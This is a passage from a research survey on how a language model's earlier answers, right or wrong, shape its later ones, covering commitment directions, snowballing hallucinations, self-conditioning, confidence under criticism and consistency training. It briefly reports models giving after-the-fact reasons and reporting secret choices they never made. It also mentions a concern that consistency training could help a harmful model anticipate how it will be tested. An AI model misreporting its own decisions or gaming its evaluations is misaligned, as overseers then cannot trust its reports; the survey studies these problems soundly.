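This difference, d_q, is the commitment direction of question q. It depends only on the first question and its answer, because the second question has not yet appeared at that point.

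Each question in a pair has its own commitment direction, and Armstrong tested whether the similarity of the two directions predicts the coupling. Armstrong measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways. Armstrong used half of the entities to choose the layer and the other half to test the prediction. In the second half, the rank correlation between similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the 22 models and was generally higher in larger ones. The questions had the same wording in both halves, so the result doesn't show that the prediction would work for new kinds of question.

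Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the questions' texts and of the model's internal states just before each answer, because two questions with similar directions might simply be similar questions. The correlation fell to between 0.27 and 0.68, so some of the prediction comes from the answers themselves. For second answers that the instruction-tuned models gave with less than 90 per cent confidence, where prediction would be most useful, the correlation averaged only 0.53, against 0.75 where they were at least 99 per cent confident.

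The commitment directions also have a large common part. Armstrong averaged them over all the questions to get a single shared direction, g, scaled to length 1, and then removed it from the residual stream with

h ← h − (h·g − m)g

Here h·g is how far the vector h extends along g, and m is the average of h·g on ordinary text. The edit sets every vector's value along g to m and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Armstrong applied the edit at every position, in the layers where later tokens pick up information about the first answer.

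At most 15 per cent of the coupling remained in any model, and at most 17 per cent when Armstrong grouped the pairs by the model's confidence. In the example above, a coupling of 1.2 would fall to 0.18 if 15 per cent remained. Removing a random direction from the same layers left between 75 and 106 per cent of it.

The finding is informative because erasing just one direction, the same for chess and for politicians, was almost enough to remove the coupling. Erasing every trace of the first answer would remove it by definition, since the two conversations would then be identical. However, the direction may represent something quite simple, such as whether the last answer was yes, combined with the model's general leaning towards yes or no.

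Some evidence supports this simpler reading. Armstrong also removed the direction when the models answered single questions, where there was no earlier answer to erase. Qwen3-1.7B then changed its answer to 40 per cent of the questions and Qwen3-4B to 34 per cent, although 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept at least 90 per cent of their answers. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general disposition to answer yes or no.

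Removing it can also damage a model's other abilities. In Gemma-2-27B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose to 15 times its normal level. Most of the damage came from editing the first token, to which many models direct much of their attention. When that token was left unedited, perplexity rose by 10 per cent in Gemma-2-27B and by at most 1.3 per cent in the other instruction-tuned models, while the coupling stayed almost as low as with the full edit. Armstrong still advises against deploying the edit without testing it on the task in question. None of the tests required a model to stay consistent over several turns, and the edit could do harm in tasks that do.

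### When the same direction has the opposite effect

A direction that encodes the first answer doesn't determine how that answer will affect the second. To measure this effect, Armstrong took the conversation with a first No, added a fixed step along the shared direction towards Yes, and recorded which way the second answer moved. In the table, the "reversed" columns give the percentage of questions for which the second answer moved towards No, and the "positive" columns give the percentage of pairs with positive coupling.

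| Model | Reversed: base | Reversed: instruction-tuned | Positive: base | Positive: instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 49 | 93 | 48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 14 | 74 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21 | 43 | 63 | 44 |

Instruction tuning increased the reversals in all three models. A later instruction-tuned release built on the same Qwen3-4B base had reversals for 96 per cent of questions and positive coupling for only 12 per cent of pairs. Two models with the same pretraining therefore respond very differently to their earlier answers. Three matched pairs are too few to show that instruction tuning always has this effect, and Armstrong doesn't identify which part of the training causes it.

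The sign of the coupling depends mainly on the second question. How much the second answer moved in response to the fixed step predicted the coupling fairly well in 19 of the 20 models Armstrong tested this way, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.95. How strongly the first answer registered along the shared direction predicted it poorly or not at all.

Larger models also spread the coupling over more attention heads. Armstrong copied the outputs of the ten most important heads from the Yes conversation into the No conversation. This reproduced the whole coupling in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, but only 28 to 40 per cent of it in the models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. A researcher who found the responsible heads in a small model would therefore have only a partial explanation of the coupling in a large one.

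The system prompt can also change how one answer affects another. Armstrong repeated the test on six models, replacing the survey instructions with a prompt that began "You are a helpful assistant". Five relied on broadly the same heads. In the later Qwen3-4B release, positive couplings rose from 12 to 81 per cent of pairs, and the ten heads that had carried the effect under the survey prompt now had the opposite effect. The questions and forced answers were the same, so the meaning of the questions can't explain all the negative couplings under the survey prompt. An operator who reworded an assistant's instructions after testing how its answers affect one another would have to test again.

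### Whether it matters who gave the answer

Armstrong put every first answer in the model's own turn and did not test the same "Yes" in the user's turn or attributed to another model. The experiment therefore shows that an answer in the context changes the next one, but not whether it matters that the model appears to have written it. The effect might have been the same if a user had said that chess is a sport.

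The study has other limitations. It is a preprint by a single author. Each first answer was a single word forced on the model, and one of the two in each comparison was necessarily the answer the model was less likely to give. Armstrong also switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models that have one. A model that reasons before its second answer might notice that the first was wrong, or write out the first answer's implications and follow them more closely.

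Another experiment did vary the source of the answer, but it asked the same question twice. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model that could see its own original answer when it answered the question again was biased towards keeping it. The bias almost disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model of similar size. This effect may not extend to pairs of different questions, where the model has no earlier answer to the second question to keep.

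### The essay experiment

The best-known claim that authorship matters comes from an experiment on attitudes. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with what they do or learn. In Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of smokers who learn of the evidence against smoking. They could stop, but they are more likely to find fault with the evidence or think of a grandmother who has chain-smoked to the age of 90.

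In a standard test, people write an essay against their own view, and many then move towards the view in the essay. The shift is larger when they believe they chose to write the essay, and may not occur at all when somebody ordered them to. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried this test on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. It then rated Putin on four questions about his leadership and his effects on Russia. The prompt described the rating as an unrelated task and instructed the model to rely on its broad knowledge, not on the essay. In a first study with 150 conversations, the essays for and against Putin shifted the ratings strongly toward the position they argued.

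A second study, with 900 conversations, varied the instruction. In one version, the researchers told GPT-4o whether to write a positive or a negative essay. In the other, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful because they already had more of the other. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
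|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with the control essays, a positive essay raised the rating by 0.95 without a choice and by 1.24 with one. A negative essay lowered it by 0.81 without a choice and by 1.09 with one. Apparent choice made the shift about a third larger, and both differences were statistically significant. Better essays could also have caused the larger shift, so Lehr and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate the essays' quality and how positive they were about Putin. Controlling for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice.

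Lehr and colleagues accept that some of the shift could come from having a positive or negative text in the context. But they argue that this doesn't explain why choice would matter, and conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self, though they don't claim that it has feelings. However, about three quarters of the shift in their data occurred even when GPT-4o had no choice, which suggests that the context accounts for a large part of it. People given no choice usually change their views little.

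Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that the offer of a choice is itself text in the context. Small changes in a prompt's wording or format often have large effects on a model's output, and nobody takes those as signs of a self. They also repeated the first study three times, varying whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user supplied it, which is the control that Armstrong's study lacks. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position in both cases.

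This shows that an essay can affect GPT-4o's ratings even if GPT-4o didn't write it. The result doesn't explain the effect of choice, because Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, in which every prompt offered a choice. In *Reply to Cummins et al.*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny that they anthropomorphized the model and present new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence.

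A model may show the effect of choice without having a self. In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, a model uses earlier text as evidence about which pattern to continue. An essay praising a politician is fairly good evidence of what the writer thinks if the writer freely chose to write it, and weaker evidence if the writer was ordered to. A model that has learned this from human writing would continue the conversation differently in the two cases, because a writer who chose freely is more likely to be a sincere admirer. This would also explain why an answer attributed to another model had so little influence, since it is poor evidence of what the present speaker would say.

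An experiment could test this explanation by putting the essay in the user's turn and varying whether the user says he chose to write it. If choice matters only for essays in the model's own turn, the case for something like a self would be stronger. The existing results also cover only one model, which OpenAI has since replaced, and one politician.

### Reporting a choice that was never made

In all these experiments, the earlier answer is in the context. People also ask models about decisions that don't appear in the context. Suppose a moderator shows the assistant the plumber's post, tells it to decide privately whether to remove it and reply only "Done", and then pastes in angry comments from other members. The moderator then asks what the assistant had decided before the comments arrived, and it says "Remove". The moderator might conclude that the comments had no influence.

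Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, calls this inference the error of deferred commitment. The error is to treat a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made it. The paper's example is a guessing game in which a user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply "DONE". Later in the conversation, the user asks for the number, and the model says "7".

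Suppose the user plays the game many times. The model picks its most likely token until the final question, then picks tokens with some randomness. Every game has the same transcript up to that question, so the model is in the same state each time. If it then says "7" in one game and "3" in another, the difference can only have arisen while it was producing the final answer. It may have favoured 7 all along, but it had not chosen 7 in one game and 3 in the other before the final question.

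Shkolnikov tested this on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with ten numbered options. When the models were told to choose one secretly, the choices they reported were spread across all ten. When the context stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that number about 99.9 per cent of the probability, so they could keep a secret choice if the context contained one.

In a further test, Shkolnikov let a model pick a number at random and put that number into the conversation. The model's later preference followed this random choice in about 99 per cent of cases.

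The models' explanations for their choices followed the same order. When a number had come up by chance and a model was asked for its reason, it gave one that fitted the number. When the context had already supplied both a choice and a reason, the model reported that reason. If the assistant explains its "Yes" about home traders only when a moderator asks, it may be producing the explanation for the first time.

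If a model changes its answer about what its secret is during a game, that is poor evidence that it has abandoned an earlier decision. Luo and colleagues asked models for their secret at different points in a game, got different answers, and concluded that the models' beliefs had drifted. Shkolnikov later found similar changes when the models had no secret to report, and almost none when the context stated one.

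The argument assumes that the transcript contains everything the model has written. A reasoning model might write "I'll take 7" in its hidden reasoning before replying "DONE", and would then have made a choice. It could report that choice later only if the developer's system kept the reasoning in the context. The moderator can avoid the problem by having the assistant write down its ruling, with a reason, before it sees the comments.

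Once a model has written down an answer, its later answers can draw on it, even if the first was a matter of chance. Shkolnikov gave models factual records and asked yes/no questions about them. In the cases where the usual random choice of tokens could produce a false answer at all, it did so about one time in five, sometimes even though the model gave the true answer a higher probability. Such an answer looks the same in the transcript as one the model strongly favoured, and later answers may build on the mistake. In the chess example, a model that was equally likely to say Yes or No to "Is chess a sport?" would go on to call chess physically demanding with a probability of 0.60 in half of its conversations and 0.31 in the other half, depending on its first answer.

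## When earlier answers are wrong: persistence, spread and correction

A wrong answer in the transcript can persist if the model repeats or defends it, and can spread if it leads the model to make new mistakes it would otherwise have avoided. Zhang, Press and colleagues demonstrated both early on in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes/no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities.

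GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is 9685. When asked separately, it recognized that 13 is not a factor of 9677. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nearly always began their answers to such problems with "Yes" or "No", although the problems take several steps and a transformer has only one pass through its layers to produce that first word. GPT-3.5 was wrong 60 per cent of the time and GPT-4 83 per cent. The "Yes" or "No" stayed in the context, and the models went on to justify it.

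In new sessions, GPT-3.5 recognized 67 per cent of the false claims in its own explanations and GPT-4 recognized 87 per cent. The 2024 version of the paper added Llama 2 70B, which recognized 94 per cent. Every number in the test was prime, so the correct answer to a question about a factor was always "No". A general tendency to say "No" might therefore explain some of this success, but it would not explain the results for senators and flights, where the models' original mistake was to say "Yes". The models evidently had the knowledge to reject many of these claims but made them anyway to support a wrong answer.

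### Errors that make more errors likely

Snowballing happens within a single response. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens over many turns, using a task that is easy at every step. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn, the user sends a word, and the model adds its number to a running total and reports the result. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

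If a model gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake, then the probability of a flawless run of H steps is p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is about 69, so a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Raising p to 0.999 increases H to about 693.

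Real runs fell far short of this. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still flawless by turn 15. A constant accuracy of 95.5 per cent would produce that result. Qwen3-32B started well above this, so its accuracy must have fallen during the run, whereas the formula assumes that accuracy stays constant.

One possible reason models become less accurate over many turns is that the context gets longer, whatever it contains. Another is self-conditioning, in which a model's own errors make further errors more likely. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote the earlier answers themselves, with a chosen proportion of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an update to the running total as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an entirely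 correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which shows the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the proportion of errors rose, and length can't explain that because the number of turns stayed the same.

Larger models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still got worse as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same tendency as in-context learning. A model continues the pattern in its context, and a transcript full of wrong totals gives it examples of bad arithmetic. If so, a model that learns well from examples in its context might also copy the errors in them.

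Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Gemma 3 models prompted to think step by step still got worse. This might be because the Qwen3 models were trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers rather than likely continuations. But the system also removed the Qwen3 models' reasoning after each turn and left the Gemma models' reasoning, errors included, in the context, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

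The evidence from agents, models that take a series of actions to complete a task, is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and estimated that self-conditioning might account for 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. In these failures an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake, but an agent that didn't know what else to do would have looked much the same.

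### A wrong value that persists

In the running-sum test, a model could add correctly to a wrong total and still report a wrong total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) directly examined how such errors persist in Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. The model received 400 records one at a time. For each, it had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code, add two numbers and report whether the code had appeared before.

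Without added text, the model never lost count in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, but its errors in recognizing repeated codes rose from about 2 per 1,000 steps in the first half to 11 in the second. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, while copying and adding were affected much less, if at all. Context meant to help with one part of a task can also disrupt another. A list of the codes that had already appeared helped the model recognize repeats but made it lose count in every run.

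In a further experiment, with no added blocks, Serval increased the count in one of the model's own earlier answers by 10. The model carried the error forward in all 20 runs without correcting it. At each step it added one to the last number it had written, which would have been right if that number had been correct. An error like this can persist without any loss of skill, so testing the model on single steps would not reveal it.

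When every later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. Serval also tested reminders against the irrelevant blocks. The model lost count in none of 20 runs with the reminder, but in 15 without it. However, the reminders came from a program that always had the right count, and the tests covered only one small model.

### Seeing the first answer, then hearing a contradiction

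Models sometimes stick to a wrong answer and sometimes drop a right one as soon as somebody objects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured both tendencies in one experiment. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for each city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". This prompt also reported advice from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

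Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5 per cent when it couldn't. When the adviser disagreed with the first answer, the rates were 39.2 per cent with that answer visible and 85.0 per cent with it hidden. Gemma never changed its answer when it could see the first one and received no advice.

Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence Bayes' rule would give, based on Gemma's initial confidence and the adviser's accuracy. In the table, a positive score means Gemma was overconfident in its first answer, and a negative score means it was underconfident.

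| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

Seeing its own answer made Gemma more confident, even though this gave it no new information. When the answer was hidden, on average disagreement lowered Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times as much as it should have, while agreement had almost exactly the right effect.

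A worked example shows how these tendencies combine. Suppose Gemma gives its first answer a probability of 0.80 and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the probability should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

This is a fall of 0.17, so Gemma should keep its answer with less confidence. If the answer is hidden and Gemma overreacts by the average factor of 2.58, the probability falls by 0.43 to 0.37, and Gemma switches. If the answer is visible, disagreement still has about twice the effect it should, lowering the probability by 0.34, but seeing the answer adds about 0.21. The result is 0.80 − 0.34 + 0.21 = 0.67, so Gemma keeps its answer. This is close to the ideal 0.63 only because the undue boost from seeing the answer largely cancels the overreaction to disagreement.

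Gemma even reacted to an adviser that was right 50 per cent of the time on questions with two options, which is no better than a coin toss. When this adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden from Gemma, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 0.77. For an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy, this threshold was 0.96, although Bayes' rule would put it at 0.70.

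Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether Gemma was just copying its visible answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed these planted wrong answers 74.5 per cent of the time, but its own answers only 8.8 per cent. It was therefore doing more than copying, although it still kept about a quarter of the planted errors on a trivial task. It might well keep wrong answers to harder questions more often.

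GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, also favoured answers they could see, so the protection that reasoning gave in the running-sum task may not extend to this bias. A model's stated confidence may not help either. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that it depends more on how committed the model is to an answer than on whether the answer is right.

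### Wrong turns in conversation

In ordinary conversations, people often reveal what they want a little at a time. For example, a moderator might ask the assistant to draft a rule about posting addresses, and later add that it should cover only private homes and exempt warnings about danger. If the assistant has already drafted a rule for all addresses, it may keep patching that draft when it would do better to start again.

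*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, comparing complete instructions given at once with the same information spread over several turns. Performance was 39 per cent lower on average when the information was spread out. The models' reliability fell more than their ability. The paper concluded that models that go wrong during a conversation do not recover.

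Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the performance loss in multi-turn conversation to models misunderstanding what users mean, not to a lack of ability. Their method for reducing these misunderstandings significantly reduced the loss. The two accounts are compatible, since a misunderstanding could cause the first wrong answer, which could then be harder to correct because it is already in the conversation.

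In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) edited completed conversations of this kind to find out how much the model's own replies contribute. They replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the same model write the last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations and five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

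This small average combines gains and losses, because removing a model's replies removes both its useful work and its mistakes. Shortening the context did not cause the improvement. In 264 of the conversations, scores rose by 0.069 when Li and colleagues replaced the original reply with a single "Acknowledged" and by 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the reply's length.

Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the complete instruction. They replaced one reply at a time and had the model write all its later replies again. In 63.7 per cent of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements made no difference. Some of the improvements may have come from giving the model another attempt, because the chosen conversations had gone badly and each gave about six chances for a replacement to help.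 Even so, the results suggest that the harm often comes from particular replies and that deleting the whole record would be wasteful.

### Early commitment inside a model's reasoning

A model that reasons before answering can also make a mistake in its reasoning. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain models were at each token as they reasoned about mathematics, science and programming problems. A classifier then used these measurements to predict whether the final answer would be wrong.

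For some combinations of model and test, the early part of the reasoning predicted failure better than the whole did. Thoria and colleagues call this committed failure and interpret it as the model settling on a wrong approach early. In other cases, uncertainty built up throughout, and the classifier predicted failure best from the complete reasoning. The framework's predictions held in 20 of 23 combinations. However, the classifier used averages and maximums over the text, so a long confident stretch at the end could also hide an early warning sign. The pattern shows where failure is easiest to detect, which may not be where it becomes unavoidable.

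*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly when a model settles on an answer. Qwen3-4B had to write several lines of working on simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers was even, before giving a verdict. The researchers calculated the log-odds of the two possible verdicts at every token. On average, the model's preference reached log-odds of 2 and stopped switching between verdicts 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared.

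We can expect a model's preference to settle somewhat before it stops writing, since it may still have a line or two to write after finishing the sum. But the preference also settled early in eight cases where the verdict was wrong, so a stable preference doesn't indicate a correct verdict. If a model settles on an answer before it finishes reasoning, the text that follows may do little to test that answer.

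### Comparing the remedies

The best-supported way to avoid the first error is to have the model reason before answering. When Zhang, Press and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their questions, the models made no errors on the questions about senators, and erred on at most 10 per cent of those about primes and at most 30 per cent of those about flights. In about 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining errors, it still made a false claim that it could recognize as false when asked about it separately. Reasoning first delays the commitment to an answer, but a mistake in the reasoning can also lead to further mistakes.

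Telling a model to check its earlier answers in the same conversation works less well. In the running-sum task, self-checking initially helped the Gemma 3 models, but the extra text used up the context window and their accuracy later collapsed. It barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Trimming the history can keep old errors from making new ones more likely. Gemma 3 12B did better the fewer recent turns it could see. Trimming suits a running sum because the model needs only the latest total and the next word, but most conversations depend on more of their history. If the forum's operator trimmed the drafting conversation this way, the assistant might lose the detail that the rule covers only private homes. Trimming also can't repair a total that is already wrong if the earlier words needed to recalculate it are gone. Serval's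 reminder repaired a wrong value only because something outside the model supplied the right one.

When nobody knows the right answer, the user can ask the question again in a new conversation. The old answer can't influence the new one, which is why GPT-4 could reject so many of its own claims. Kumaran and colleagues' results also support hiding the old answer, since Gemma's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when it saw neither its answer nor any advice. The new prompt should also leave out objections, because Gemma overreacted most to disagreement when its answer was hidden.

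Majority voting can't help when the wrong answers agree. Thoria and colleagues expect this to happen when a model commits early to the same wrong approach each time. In the running-sum task, majority voting improved Gemma 3 12B only slightly, much less than step-by-step reasoning did with the same number of tokens.

A check by another model or a person avoids some of these problems, but its timing matters. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) planted 346 false statements at the start of a financial analysis that passed through four AI agents. The agents turned raw figures into calculations, then into prose, and then into approved conclusions. GPT-4o detected 72.0 per cent of the errors at the first stage but 50.9 per cent at the last, and 23.7 per cent reached the final output completely undetected. By the last stage, a reader would see a plausible conclusion instead of a wrong figure they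 could look up.

This gives the forum a reason to check the assistant's "Yes" about home traders before it affects any rulings. The moderator could ask the same question in a new conversation that mentions neither the earlier answer nor the plumber. If the assistant now says "No", she shouldn't rely on either answer. If it says "Yes" again, it may be right or may have repeated the same mistake, so someone still has to decide what the forum means by a business and write that into the assistant's instructions.

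## Making consistency a goal of training

Asking the assistant the same question in a new conversation only shows whether its answer is stable. Developers would prefer a model that already gives compatible answers to related questions, and some now train for this.

### How easily a moral verdict changes

The need for consistency is clearest in moral judgment, where small changes in presentation can reverse a model's verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each one in 11 ways. Some versions changed a trivial detail such as the weather. Others added a line meant to sway the reader, or retold the story from another point of view. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all kept the original conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet,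 DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, both or neither.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also left some posts unchanged and varied how they asked for the verdict.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same request repeated) | 8.3 |
| A minor detail or sentence | 7.5 |
| A line meant to sway the reader | 10.8 |
| The point of view | 24.3 |
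| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8 |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5 |
| No instructions, only the post | 55.0 |

Minor edits had no more effect than repeating the request, but retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, had a much larger effect. Across the rewritten posts, 58 per cent of the changed verdicts either cleared a narrator whom the model had blamed or blamed one whom it had cleared.

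In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's request for Earl Grey because caffeine has often made her anxious, then asks whether he was in the wrong. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When a rewritten version replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three models blamed him. The new line was meant to help him, so simple agreement with the user can't explain the change.

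The last three rows of the table come from only 100 posts, chosen to include equal numbers of the four verdicts. Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, and made up over half of the full collection but only a quarter of this sample. The effect of changing the instructions may therefore look larger than it would on ordinary posts. The 55 per cent is the least certain figure, because the models gave free-form advice and another model had to infer a verdict from it.

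Reasoning before answering did not solve the problem. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva note that this is well above the 12.4 per cent average for the rewritten posts in the main study. However, the reasoning models judged a sample that overrepresented posts with unstable verdicts, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning made things worse. Posts that prompted the models to recheck their conclusions also produced less agreement, probably because difficult posts cause both. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other developers have since released new models, which may be more consistent.

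### When uniformity is a fault

A model can also be too uniform. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether to steal food and whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. Other models classified the reasons in each answer by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stages concern punishment and self-interest, the middle stages social expectations and rules, and the highest stages abstract principles.

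The models gave reasons from the two highest stages in 86 per cent of their answers, whereas about half of human reasoning falls in the fourth stage. They also reasoned at nearly the same stage about every dilemma, while people tend to reason at different stages about different problems. The average stage ranged from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, and a standard measure of agreement across dilemmas exceeded 0.90 for every model. Kasat and colleagues conclude that the models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without adapting their reasoning to the case.

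This goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A stage describes the kind of reason given, so two answers at stage five can rest on different considerations and reach different verdicts. The human average also isn't a standard of good reasoning. A more telling result is that some models uniformly justified their choices with high principles, but the actions they chose fitted a lower stage.

Consistency means treating like cases alike and treating cases differently when they differ in ways that matter. A training method that rewarded only identical answers could stabilize the Reddit verdicts by making the model ignore details that should affect them.

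### Scoring answers together

Pres and colleagues, who trace sycophancy to objectives that score each answer separately, propose a more general target. A consistency function, φ, takes a set of related inputs together with the model's answers and returns a score. For two inputs, it can be written as

φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) = −1 if R(x₁, x₂) holds and S(y₁, y₂) does not, and 0 otherwise

R is a relation between the inputs, and S is the relation the answers should have when R holds. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both contain the plumber's post, but in one the moderator says she would keep it. R holds because the inputs differ only in her opinion, and S requires the same ruling on both, which is called invariance. In other cases, called equivariance, the answers should differ in a predictable way. If one moderator asks "Should this post stay up?" and another asks "Should this post come down?", S requires opposite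 answers.

Developers can then train the model to maximize

L(θ) + λ E[φ]

where θ stands for the weights and L for an ordinary objective, such as how well the model reproduces correct answers. E[φ] is the average consistency score over the model's answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

Without L, the training could produce a useless model. A model that answers "Yes" to everything never changes its answer when a question is reworded, so it gets a perfect score for invariance. It would fail on the pair of questions about the post, because it would answer that the post should both stay up and come down. But a model that gave the wrong answer to every yes/no question would pass both tests.

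If L is accuracy, a model that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly but changes its answer in 10 per cent of rewordings scores 0.9 − 0.1λ. A model that always answers "Yes" scores 0.5 if "Yes" is correct for half of the questions. The more accurate model scores higher when λ is below 4. Above that, training favours the model that always answers "Yes".

Pres and colleagues also describe alternatives to adding the two scores. A developer can discard inconsistent answers as the model produces them, or find the consistent set of probabilities closest to the model's present ones and train the model towards that set. In practice, developers usually take the simpler approach of having the model generate answers and fine-tuning it on the consistent ones.

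All these methods require someone to choose R. Pres and colleagues argue that it is easier to say how two answers should relate than to write the correct answer to each question, and that language models can help judge the relation. Judging by the Reddit posts, the relation isn't always easy to state. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the first-person and third-person versions as the same dilemma, but a careful reader might discount a narrator's flattering account of himself more than the same account from a bystander. Deciding whether that difference should change the verdict is much like deciding whether a difference between two cases justifies distinguishing a precedent.

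The same framework can also require a model's answers to differ. In one of Pres and colleagues' examples, a model should give similar answers to users who share a set of values, and different answers to groups whose values warrant them.

Strong pressure towards consistency has other risks. Pres and colleagues accept that it could make models rigid where they need to respond to context. It might also encourage a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help a model with harmful aims anticipate how people will test it. They predict, but have not shown, that models trained to describe their own behaviour accurately would generally be easier to oversee.

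### A contradiction with several repairs

Even when everyone agrees on how answers should relate to each other, that relation may not determine what the answers should be. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.7 to "The plumber runs a registered company" and, in another conversation, 0.5 to "The plumber does not run a registered company". The two probabilities should add up to 1 but add up to 1.2.

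Lowering the second probability from 0.5 to 0.3 removes the contradiction, and so does lowering the first from 0.7 to 0.5. Lowering both by 0.1, to 0.6 and 0.4, works equally well. All three pairs sum to 1, so the consistency requirement gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

The company register would settle which repair is better. If the plumber is registered, the log-probability of the truth is −0.36 after the first repair and −0.69 after the second, so L favours the first. If he isn't, the figures are −1.20 and −0.69, and L favours the second. For a question that no register can answer, such as whether the post should stay up, L needs human judgments or a written principle instead.

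### Contrast-consistent search

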